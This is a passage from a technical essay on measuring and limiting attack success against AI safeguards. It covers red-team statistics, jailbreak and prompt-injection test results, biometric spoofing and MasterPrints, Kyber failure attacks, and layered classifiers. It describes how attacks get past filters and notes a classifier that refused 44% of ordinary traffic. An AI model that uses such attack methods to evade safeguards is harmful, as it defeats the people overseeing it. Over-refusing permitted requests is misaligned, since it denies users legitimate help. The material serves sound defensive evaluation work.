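False alarms also distort the rate for single attempts when real successes are rare. If the judge recognises a share t of the harmful answers, and α is the true share of answers that are harmful, then

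reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α), and so α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

If the judge counts 90% of real successes (t) and 1% of failed attacks (f) as successes, a reported rate of 2% means a true rate of about 1.1%, and about half of the reported successes are false alarms. This correction works only if the testers have measured t and f on answers like those in the test, because a judge that is accurate on English answers may do badly on translated ones.

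For tests with many attempts, it is safer for people to read the answers that the judge flags. With 100 goals and 200 attempts at each, a judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 200 of 20,000 harmless answers, and one person could read those 200 in a day or two. People would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the judge may have missed real successes.

### What a failed attack shows

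In the browser test, none of the 1,290 attempts got past auto mode when it was protecting Opus 5. By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt is at most about 1 in 430, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not really independent, so counting scenarios is more cautious. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the same rule implies that attackers like these could succeed within ten attempts in at most about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

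A null result is more convincing if the same attackers have succeeded against something else. The red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 without added safeguards, and in 81 against Opus 4.8, so the attacks were not too weak to find anything. Similarly, OpenAI found its older models highly vulnerable to GPT-Red.

Willison's example of the AI assistant that did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts is harder to interpret. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval ran the challenge, in which about 2,000 people emailed his assistant. It had instructions never to reveal passwords or obey commands sent by email. Zero successes in 6,000 attempts gives an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the success rate per attempt.

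But 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people averages only three each, so most participants had little chance to learn from their failures. The challenge shows that a casual attacker is unlikely to succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about an expert who spends a month on it. Willison says that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. He also doesn't mention any weaker assistant that the same people managed to fool, so it is hard to know how good they were.

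Null results become less informative as developers train against the attacks in a test. A perfect score on such a test is now only a minimum requirement. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan test because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

### Hours and money

A human tester's attempt can take ten seconds or a week, so testers can report hours worked instead of the number of attempts, as Ziegler did with his contractors.

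OpenAI's card for the original GPT-5, as VentureBeat describes it, mentioned more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each. The total shows that OpenAI made a serious effort, but a developer deciding whether a system is safe enough also needs to know how many hours it took to find each failure.

The average time per success will be too low if it leaves out the hours spent by testers who failed. Suppose ten testers have up to ten hours each, and two succeed, one after two hours and the other after four. The successful testers took three hours on average. But the other eight spent 80 hours without success, so the group spent 86 hours on two successes, or 43 hours per success.

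If nobody succeeds in T hours of testing, a version of the rule of three puts the average time per success at no less than about T/3, with 95% confidence. For example, 100 hours without a success supports a claim that a success takes at least about 33 hours on average. This assumes that the chance of success is the same in every hour. Testers who are learning will speed up, which breaks that assumption, so a report should list how long each person worked and when each success came.

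Attacks by people and by programs can be compared by converting hours and computing fees into money, but the comparison has to use the attacker's money. Irarrázaval's challenge used $500 worth of computing, but that was the cost of running the assistant, and the people sending emails spent almost nothing. They also had an advantage that a criminal would lack, because Irarrázaval was expecting them. Google suspended an account over the number of incoming emails, and a real target would probably have noticed that many too.

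Finding an attack can take much more effort than reusing it. If an expert spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, the next person can use it in a minute. Gray Swan's collections consist largely of attacks that also work on models other than the one they were written for. So a high effort per success protects a system only if attackers can't share or reuse what they find. Testers should also measure how often their best attack works when they repeat it, and on how many goals it works.

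### A minimum report

Developers have no common standard for reporting red-team results. When VentureBeat compared four developers in the spring of 2026, only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google gave no figures for prompt injection. Meta had published results for its protective software, which reduced the attack success rate on a public test from 17.6% to 1.75%. It had not published results for repeated attempts.

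OpenAI has since started publishing such results. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives prompt-injection rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts and, for jailbreaks, how often the model withstands all n attempts as n increases. Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 5, most recently the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Opus 5 figures shouldn't be applied to them.

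Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success in advance, keep every prompt and answer, including the failures, and check the judge against human verdicts. They also recommend giving the unaltered request as many attempts as the jailbreak gets. Otherwise researchers may credit the jailbreak with successes that came from repetition alone. Because the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts increase, a report should give results for several numbers of attempts.

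A useful report could still be short. Here is what one might contain if the photo-sharing site hired four people to get prohibited pictures past its filter (the results are invented):

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | Testers try to post any of 50 prohibited pictures. They may crop or recolour them, and see only whether the site accepts each upload. |
| Success by number of attempts | 2 pictures got through within 1 attempt, 6 within 10 and 11 within 100. |
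| Cost | 160 hours and $8,000 in pay, or about 15 hours and $730 per successful picture. |
| Best attack | One kind of alteration worked on 9 of the 50 pictures. |
| Repeatability | 10 of the 11 successful files got through again on all of ten further uploads. |
| Safeguards | Account bans were off. With bans on, 3 of the 50 pictures got through. |
| Judge error | Two people checked 12 apparent successes and rejected 1, because the picture was no longer recognisable. |
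| Retest after repair | The filter blocked all 11 old files. New testers got 7 other files through in another 160 hours. |

A site that reported only the first attempt would give its failure rate as 4%. The rest of the report shows that an attacker with a hundred attempts could post 22% of the pictures, mostly with one trick, and that banning accounts would prevent much of this.

The retest needs both parts because blocking the 11 old files shows only that the repair covers those files. The 7 new successes show how much harder the filter has become to fool. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then running new rounds with its latest attacker programs. If the second group of testers is less skilled than the first, the filter will seem to have improved more than it has, so the site should choose both groups in the same way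 and give them the same amount of time.

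## Error limits already set with attackers in mind

Phone makers and cryptographers already set error limits for systems that people attack. A phone maker has one limit on how often a stranger's fingerprint unlocks a phone by chance and another on how often a thief's fake finger does. Cryptographers may use a single limit, set low enough to withstand someone searching for errors. Engineers who design industrial plants have separate standards for accidents and attacks.

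### Why Google tests phones with fake fingers

A phone with fingerprint or face unlock compares each new scan with scans its owner stored earlier, and unlocks if they are similar enough. The *false match rate* is how often such a system accepts a randomly chosen person other than the owner. Google calls it the false acceptance rate.

*Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018) explains why Google stopped relying on this rate alone. Phone makers had borrowed it from machine learning, where it describes performance on random inputs, so it gives little information about how well a phone resists an attacker. For example, a face scanner might accept every printed photo of its owner and still have a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, because the rate is measured on random people's faces, not on photos of the owner.

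Google therefore added two more rates. The spoof acceptance rate is how often a phone accepts a copy of its owner, such as a photo, a recording or a moulded fingerprint. The impostor acceptance rate is how often it accepts someone who imitates the owner. Google's instructions for testers, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, include a separate impostor test only for voice.

Google allowed "strong" biometrics a rate of up to 7% because most fingerprint readers were already at about that level. It based the limit on what manufacturers could do at the time, not on an estimate of how many thefts would be acceptable. Mohan thought the limit could come down as the technology improved, but it is still 7%.

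### Current limits for strangers, fakes and repeated attempts

Google's rules for Android 17 phones sort biometric sensors into three classes, with Class 3 the most secure. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) applies to products whose makers want certification from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's publication SP 800-63B-4, gives the limits for US government services.

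| Rules | Random wrong person | Deliberate spoof | Consecutive failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android, Class 3 | below 1 in 50,000 | 7% | PIN or password after at most 20 |
| Android, Class 2 | below 1 in 50,000 | 20% | PIN, password or Class 3 sensor after 3 |
| Android, Class 1 | below 1 in 50,000 | 30% | PIN, password or Class 3 sensor after 3 |
| FIDO, levels 2 and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 7% for each type of fake | a separate FIDO document sets the limit |
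| FIDO, levels 1 and 1+ | 1 in 10,000 | 15% for each type of fake | a separate FIDO document sets the limit |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | 1 in 10,000 | below 7% (recommended) | delays after 5, biometrics off after 50 (10 and 100 with good spoof detection) |

Android's rules allow a phone in the top class to accept fakes 7% of the time, 3,500 times the rate allowed for strangers. The 7% is an overall figure for several types of fake. Any single type is allowed to succeed up to 40% of the time, although the rules strongly recommend a limit of 7% for each. A thief who knows which type works best on a particular phone could therefore succeed much more than 7% of the time. FIDO avoids this problem by applying its limit to each type separately.

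The attempt limits protect well against strangers. At a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, a stranger with 20 attempts has at most about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting in. A thief with a fake that works 7% of the time would have a 77% chance if the 20 attempts were independent, but attempts with the same fake probably aren't. If one fake in 14 always worked and the others never did, the average would also be 7%, but more attempts wouldn't help. The limits don't distinguish between these two cases.

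Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only together with a physical device that the user has to possess, partly because the false match rate leaves out active impersonation. They also point out that faces and fingerprints aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass. They ban voice matching entirely. The false match limit has to hold for every demographic group, so a system with a good average still fails if it too often confuses people of one sex or skin tone.

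### Testing fakes takes more work than testing strangers

For the false match rate, the FIDO Alliance requires at least 25 people at levels 1 and 2 and 245 people at levels 1+ and 2+. The laboratory can compare everyone with everyone else, so 245 people give 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. If none of them match, the rule of three gives an upper limit of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. (FIDO requires only 80% confidence, at which the limit is about half that.) With 25 people there are only 300 pairs, enough to support a limit of 1%, so at levels 1 and 2 the manufacturer must also supply its own test results for 1 in 10,000.

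This shortcut doesn't work for fakes, because somebody has to make each one. FIDO requires 14 types of fake for each of 15 people, or 210 fakes in all. The laboratory tries each fake ten times, which makes 150 attempts per type. To meet the 7% limit, a product may accept at most 10 of those 150.

Both organisations make the tests somewhat adaptive. FIDO laboratories must tailor four of the 14 types to the product's technology. Under Android's instructions for face unlock, testers first move each fake through a range of angles to find where it works best, then measure the spoof rate there.

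The results are still imprecise. If a product accepts 10 of 150 attempts with fakes, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate runs from about 3% to 12%, and that calculation assumes that ten attempts with the same fake are independent. Google's instructions recommend a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a phone that scores 7% could have a true rate from 2% to 12%.

### Is 7% too high?

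Some people in the biometrics industry think Google's limit is too loose. In Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, Frances Zelazny of Anonybit calls the permitted rate "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec calls the specification "laughably bad". The article suggests a limit closer to 1%. It also criticizes Google's classes for not distinguishing a phone that accepts 7% of fakes from one that accepts 1% or fewer.

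Both critics work for companies that sell biometric technology and would gain if businesses trusted phones' own sensors less. Their point about the classes still seems fair, since a buyer who cares about spoofs would want to know the measured rate. But a 1% limit would need a bigger test, because rejecting all 150 fakes of one type would support a limit of only about 2% at 95% confidence.

A thief also needs the phone and a copy of the owner's fingerprint before the 7% applies, and guessing the PIN may be easier. The computer scientist Nasir Memon estimates in NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* that the PIN 1234 is correct about 4% of the time.

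A stricter error limit would not satisfy every critic. Bringer (2024), in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, told NIST that tests of this kind miss the weaknesses of the most advanced products, and asked for evaluations in which a skilled person looks for vulnerabilities. NIST's final text recommends such evaluations but does not require them. They are a form of red-teaming, whereas tests of the kind Bringer criticised run a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

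### One fingerprint that matches many people

A thief may be able to unlock a phone without a copy of the owner's fingerprint. Many phones have sensors so small that they capture only part of a print. These phones therefore store several partial prints for each finger and unlock if a new scan matches any of them.

In *MasterPrint*, Roy, Memon and Ross investigated how far this weakens security by looking for MasterPrints, partial prints that happen to match many different people. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), they report a MasterPrint that matched only 1.4% of partial prints but 10.6% of people, because there were 12 partial prints for each person. The false match rate between two partial prints was 0.1%.

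Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, trained a neural network to draw fingerprints, then used a search program to find a drawing that matched as many people as possible. The search needed only the matching program's verdicts. They tested the results on people whose prints had played no part in the search:

| False match rate between two partial prints | People an ordinary print would match | People one MasterPrint matched | People five MasterPrints matched | People one DeepMasterPrint matched |
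| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.88% | 6.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.60% | 30.69% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 11% | 33.40% | 77.92% | 76.67% |

The second column is a calculation that gives an ordinary print 12 independent chances to match each person. At 0.1%, which the researchers consider realistic for phones, the crafted print matched 225 times as many people as the false match rate suggests. Much of that comes from the 12 stored prints, but it is still about 19 times as many as an ordinary print would match. The strictest setting is harder to judge, because 1.11% is only 4 of the 360 people in the test. (The 6.60% for a single MasterPrint is lower than the 10.6% in the original study. Bontrager and colleagues got their figure from Roy directly and don't explain the difference.)

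The prints worked less well on matching programs that the search had not used. With the false match rate at 0.1%, a print matched 2.78% of people on one such program and 3.61% on another, two to three times what chance would give. But a thief can try more than one print before the phone asks for a PIN. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) describes sets of ten prints, produced with newer search methods, that matched far more people than ten DeepMasterPrints did.

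These figures probably overstate the danger to a current phone. Android's limit of 1 in 50,000 is five times stricter than the strictest setting in the table, and it applies to the whole phone rather than one stored print. Bontrager and colleagues also tested images and didn't have to make a physical finger that a sensor would accept.

But the official tests might well miss a MasterPrint, because it is neither an ordinary person's finger, which testers use to measure the false match rate, nor a copy of the owner's finger, which they use to measure the spoof rate. Android's face test leaves out such universal patterns for now. According to its instructions, nobody has shown that they work on face scanners that sense depth, but future research plausibly could.

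The FIDO Alliance limits the added risk from enrolling several fingers. Each extra finger gives a stranger another chance to match, so the formula for repeated attempts gives the combined false match rate. The combined rate must be at most 1 in 10,000, so a product with a rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger may store up to five.

Many biometric systems use machine learning, so their error limits are closer to a precedent than an analogy. However, a phone thief has to hold the phone, which can stop accepting fingerprints after 20 failures, but someone attacking a chatbot can open new accounts and keep trying. FIDO's laboratories can also choose 14 reasonable types of fake fingerprint to test a reader, while nobody can list all the types of text that might fool a language model.

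### Encryption failures that reveal the key

Before two computers can communicate privately, they have to agree on a secret. In 2022 NIST chose an encryption method called Kyber for this, because future quantum computers could break the older methods. NIST renamed it ML-KEM in the final standard, FIPS 203 (2024).

Kyber protects messages by adding random noise. In simplified form, the sender turns each bit into a number, 0 for a zero and 1,665 for a one, and then disguises it. The recipient removes the disguise with a private key, but some noise remains, so the recipient rounds each number to the nearer of the two values. If the remaining noise is 832 or more, the bit comes out wrong, which is called a decryption failure.

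A chance failure is harmless, since the two computers can try again. For reliability alone, one failure in a trillion connections would be more than good enough. At that rate, a device that made 1,000 connections a day would have a failure about once every 2.7 million years.

Failures are dangerous because of where the noise comes from. Liu and Sakzad (2023), in *Lattice Codes for CRYSTALS-Kyber*, give a formula for it that amounts to

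leftover noise = e·r − s·e₁ + other noise,

where s and e are secret values that belong to the recipient, and r and e₁ are random values that the sender generated. The noise is most likely to get very large when the sender's values happen to line up with the secret ones. An attacker who acts as the sender knows r and e₁, so each failure is a hint about s and e. With enough failed messages, the attacker may be able to work out the private key and read everything that other people send to the recipient.

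Attackers can make failures more likely by choosing which messages to send. Kyber calculates the sender's random values from the message with a hash function, so an attacker can't directly choose large values to cause a failure. But the attacker can generate a huge number of messages, calculate the random values for each, and send only those most likely to fail. A quantum computer could speed up this search.

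Hövelmanns, Hülsing and Majenz (2022), in *Failing gracefully*, analysed how much such a search can achieve. Earlier security proofs had assumed, for convenience, that the attacker holds the private key and can check for failures alone. For a quantum attacker who uses the scrambling function q times, those proofs limit the chance of finding a failure to

8q²δ,

where δ is the failure probability of the worst message, averaged over keys. If δ were one in a trillion, this limit would reach 1, and so guarantee nothing, after only about 350,000 uses. With δ at 2^−128, it would take about 6 billion billion.

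Hövelmanns and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because a real attacker lacks the private key and has to send each promising message to the recipient to learn whether it fails. The number of messages the recipient will decrypt should therefore be the main limit on the attack. Their proof accordingly multiplies the attacker's advantage from searching for failure-prone messages by the number of decryption requests, which in practice serves as an attempt budget.

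Liu and Sakzad recommend a failure rate below 2^−128, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes 2^128 attempts, so at this rate a blind search for failures is about as hopeless as guessing the key. All three versions in FIPS 203 meet that target:

| Version | Failure rate | Encrypted bits sent per bit of message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^−138.8 | 24 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2^−164.8 | 34 |
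| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^−174.8 | 49 |

Settings that lower the failure rate also make encrypted messages longer and require more computation. Liu and Sakzad mention that attackers can weaken a similar method, Saber, by looking for failures across many targets at once. D'Anvers and Batsleer showed that such an attack reduces Saber's strength against quantum computers from 172 bits to 145, which cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about 130 million but still leaves the attack far out of reach.

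Machine-learning developers can't copy this approach, mainly because nobody has a formula for calculating such a rate for a neural network. Kyber's designers chose the distribution of every random number in the system, so they can calculate a failure rate of 2^−139 without seeing a failure. The calculation still depends on describing the leftover noise correctly. Liu and Sakzad found that rounding adds a large component with a flat distribution, so the noise does not follow the bell curve that some earlier researchers had assumed.

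The target also works only because failures are hard to find. Kyber's security proofs tie this difficulty to mathematical problems that experts have been unable to solve efficiently. A neural network with an equally tiny error rate might still have errors that a simple search finds in minutes, as the experiments with two spheres showed on a smaller scale.

### Safety levels and security levels in industry

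The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes one standard for the safety of industrial control systems and another for their security. The levels in the safety standard, IEC 61508, limit how often a protective system may fail dangerously, while those in the security standard, IEC 62443, describe the attackers that a system should withstand.

| Level | IEC 61508: dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation | IEC 62443: who or what the system should withstand |
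| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

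The rows do not correspond, so a plant might need safety level 3 and security level 2. IEC 62443 gives no probabilities, presumably because the chance of an attack depends on people's decisions. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but they have no such record for a saboteur who has not yet chosen a target.

IEC 61508 applies its failure rates mainly to random hardware faults. A programming mistake produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so for software the standard prescribes methods of development and checking instead of a measured rate. Most errors in machine-learning models are more like programming mistakes than random hardware faults. A developer who reported a one-in-a-billion safety level for a neural network would be applying the standard's numbers to something they were not meant to cover.

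The levels in IEC 62443 suit machine learning better because they are based on a threat model. But they rely on attack skills being scarce. That is reasonable for the controls of a chemical plant, which few people know how to attack, but anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, can take account of this. Evaluators give each attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total is its *attack potential*. Here is how they might score a hypothetical attack before and after its inventor publishes a tool for it:

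| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | up to a week: 1 | up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Access to the product | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 15 (moderate) | 1 (basic) |

A total of up to 9 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 24 as high. Evaluators search for weaknesses and test whether an attacker of a given potential could exploit them. To pass at the top level, a product must have no known practical attack that scores below 25. The result is a claim about the resources an attack requires, much like the hours and money in a red-team report.

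A similar scale for AI models would be useful, but it would go out of date faster. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, whereas developers frequently update models and the safeguards around them. Attack programs also make the scale's categories less distinct, because a layman who runs a well-trained program may do as well as an expert.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

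The European Union's AI Act applies some of the same distinctions to machine learning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or to judge whether a person can repay a loan.

The article has separate requirements for accidents and attacks. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, have to state in the instructions for use how accurate it is and how they measured this. The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups and other fail-safe plans. It also has to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures have to address tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed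 to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information.

Article 15 sets no maximum error rate or attack success rate, and it does not specify how skilled or persistent an attacker the system should withstand. Under the article, the European Commission should encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards will have to supply much of the detail. The lack of numbers is understandable in a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, but it means that two providers could reach very different conclusions about what is appropriate.

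The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Article 15 covers a general-purpose chatbot only if it is part of a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Neither article sets a pass mark, so developers who want a numerical limit have to calculate one from the harm an error could do and the attackers they expect.

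## Calculating an error limit when some users are attackers

Without a legal error limit, a developer can decide how much risk it will accept and use that to calculate the highest probability of success it can allow for a single attack attempt. The example is again the photo-sharing site. Figures below without a named source are hypothetical.

### From an acceptable risk to a limit per attempt

Suppose the site expects someone to make k attempts to post prohibited pictures, and will accept a chance of at most R that any of them works. By the formula for repeated independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per attempt. Keeping it at or below R requires

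p ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k), or roughly R/k when R is small.

For R = 1%, the limits are:

| Attempts in the campaign | Highest acceptable chance per attempt | Attempts without a success needed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The last column comes from the rule of three. A filter that lets through 1 attempt in 10,000 might be good enough when errors are accidental, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once.

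The site's operators have to count everyone's attempts. If 20 people each make 1,000 attempts in a year, and the operators want at most a 1% chance that any attempt succeeds that year, then k is 20,000 and the limit falls to 1 in 2 million.

The chance of success per attempt differs between goals, as Feng and colleagues found for jailbreaks. This makes the limit slightly too strict for an attacker stuck with one randomly chosen goal, but far too lax for one who can choose the goal. An average of 1 in 100,000 over 100 goals could come from one goal with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 99 impossible ones. An attacker who knew which goal was possible would have a 63% chance of achieving it within 1,000 attempts. The site should therefore apply the limit to the easiest goal that would do serious harm.

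### Accidents and attacks in one total

Most systems have to deal with both ordinary users and attackers. If a share λ of the inputs is hostile, and the system errs at rate e in ordinary use and a under attack, then

total error rate = (1 − λ)e + λa.

With e = 0.01%, a = 50% and λ = 0.1%, the total error rate is about 0.06%. Attacks cause about five-sixths of the errors, although only 1 input in 1,000 is hostile. They would cause half the errors even if only 1 input in 5,000 were hostile.

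| Change | Total error rate | Share of errors from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.060% | 83% |
| Ordinary errors become ten times rarer | 0.051% | 98% |
| Attacks succeed half as often | 0.035% | 71% |
| Hostile inputs become ten times rarer | 0.015% | 33% |

Making ordinary errors ten times rarer removes only 15% of all errors here. Driving away most of the attackers removes many more. The total also counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they do. If an error under attack does 50 times as much harm as an accidental one, attacks cause more than 99% of the harm in the original case.

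### When a robust model is worth its extra mistakes

The same formula shows when a robust model's extra ordinary errors are worth accepting. Let e₁ and a₁ be the accurate model's error rates in ordinary use and under attack, and e₂ and a₂ those of the robust one. Their totals are equal when

λ = (e₂ − e₁) / [(e₂ − e₁) + (a₁ − a₂)].

The robust model makes fewer errors overall than the standard model when the share of hostile inputs is above a break-even point. For example, if using the robust model raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 1% to 3% and cuts the error rate on hostile inputs from 90% to 40%, the break-even share is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.50), or about 3.8%.

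*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) made this comparison for classifiers of ImageNet photos. Its method is a form of adversarial training that also trains the model to give similar scores to a photo and its altered copy. The resulting classifier got 27.9% of attacked photos right, compared with 0.7% for one with ordinary training, but its accuracy on unaltered photos fell to 72%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced the comparison and give the break-even share as 7.1%. A developer would prefer the robust classifier only if they expected at least that share of photos to come from attackers using the kind of attack tested.

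Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the version of that classifier that its developers had released. The original tests had adjusted each photo in at most 10 steps, while the new attack took up to 1,000. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, about as low as for an undefended network. With a₁ and a₂ almost equal, the robust model has too little advantage under attack to make up for its ordinary errors, so no realistic share of attackers would justify using it. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published results came from other models, which they had not released. Still, a break-even share calculated from a weak attack can make a robust model look more worthwhile than it is.

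Raff and colleagues account for the cost of each kind of error. They make simple assumptions that favour the robust model: attacks always fool the normal model, while the robust model errs under attack only as often as in ordinary use. If both kinds of error cost the same, the two models break even when the share of inputs that are attacks equals the robust model's loss in accuracy divided by the normal model's accuracy. When 1% of inputs are attacks and the normal model is 95% accurate, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even.

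Few defences come that close, but the break-even point falls if errors under attack cost more than accidents. A robust model that is only 90% accurate breaks even at 5.3% hostile inputs if all errors cost the same, and at about 0.06% if an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an accident. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. It may recover the money from an honest customer, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad.

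The robust model costs more to train. If the extra cost is one cent per prediction and the model prevents 4.5 errors per 1,000 predictions, it saves money only when the average error costs more than $2.22.

### Making attacks cost more than they earn

These calculations treat the share of hostile inputs as fixed, but attackers tend to go where attacks pay. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average for each success. When a success is worth V to them, the attack stops paying once

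c/p > V, or p < c/V.

If each attempt costs 10 cents and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a success costs $100 on average. A spammer who earns $20 from each success should give up, while a fraudster who earns $500 should continue. To deter the fraudster, the developer can cut the chance of success below 1 in 5,000 or raise the cost per attempt above 50 cents.

Anthropic uses the second approach for its Fable models. To "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", it bills customers for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model answers. The charge applies to blocks for biology, copying the model's abilities and developing frontier language models. Innocent customers also pay for false alarms, which Anthropic says were rarest in these categories as of September 2026.

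The rule works only for attackers who want a profit and have to search for a new attack each time. If a fraudster spends $100 to find an attack and then uses it 1,000 times, the search costs 10 cents per use. Raising the cost of attempts also does little against someone who wants to hurt people and has savings to spend.

### Bans and replacement accounts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the account banned with probability d, or simply fails and lets the attacker try again. Plain failures change nothing, so only the first success or ban matters, and

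chance of success before a ban = p/(p + d).

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, this chance is about 2% per account, whereas without bans the attacker would eventually succeed. An attacker with 50 accounts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0196)^50, or about 63%.

A ban comes after about 20 attempts on average, so an attacker with 50 accounts gets about 1,000 attempts. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success to 1%, p again has to be about 1 in 100,000. If identity checks limited the attacker to five accounts, 1 in 10,000 would be enough. Cutting the number of accounts tenfold therefore helps about as much as cutting the filter's error rate tenfold. Attempt limits work the same way, but an online service, unlike a phone, has to multiply its limit by the number of accounts an attacker can open.

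Quick bans also hurt innocent users. If the filter wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless uploads and the site bans people at the first flag, someone who makes 1,000 harmless uploads has a 39% chance of losing their account. Sites therefore usually require several warnings before a ban, which lowers d.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. The developer also checks users' identities, and a person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the police.

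### Layers whose failures coincide

Developers often put several safeguards around a model. If filter A misses 2% of attacks and filter B misses 5%, it is tempting to multiply these and conclude that only 0.1% get past both. The correct calculation is

share that beats both = (share that beats A) × (share of those that also beats B).

| Of the attacks that beat A, share that also beats B | Share of all attacks that beats both |
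| --- | --- |
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 2% |

Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss some of the same inputs. An attacker also looks for inputs that get past both, so the filters will probably fail together more often under attack than in a random test.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested layers of defense together, which is the right way to measure them. Their "constitution" lists what a model may and may not discuss. A language model uses it to write many examples, and the researchers train classifiers on these. One classifier checks the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

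The researchers tested the layers on a sample of the prompts that red-teamers had used against an early version:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The last classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past all the other defenses. The calculation should multiply by that fraction, even if the classifier would have missed a much smaller share of attacks when used alone.

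In the original red-teaming, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but it exploited a software fault that let text through briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Even accurate classifiers can fail together if they depend on the same faulty software.

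### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

The early version refused 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version against chemical weapons that needed less computation than the early one. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. When they applied the improved method to the broader range of weapons covered by the early version, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

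*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Requests refused in real use | Computation, compared with the older design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
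| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
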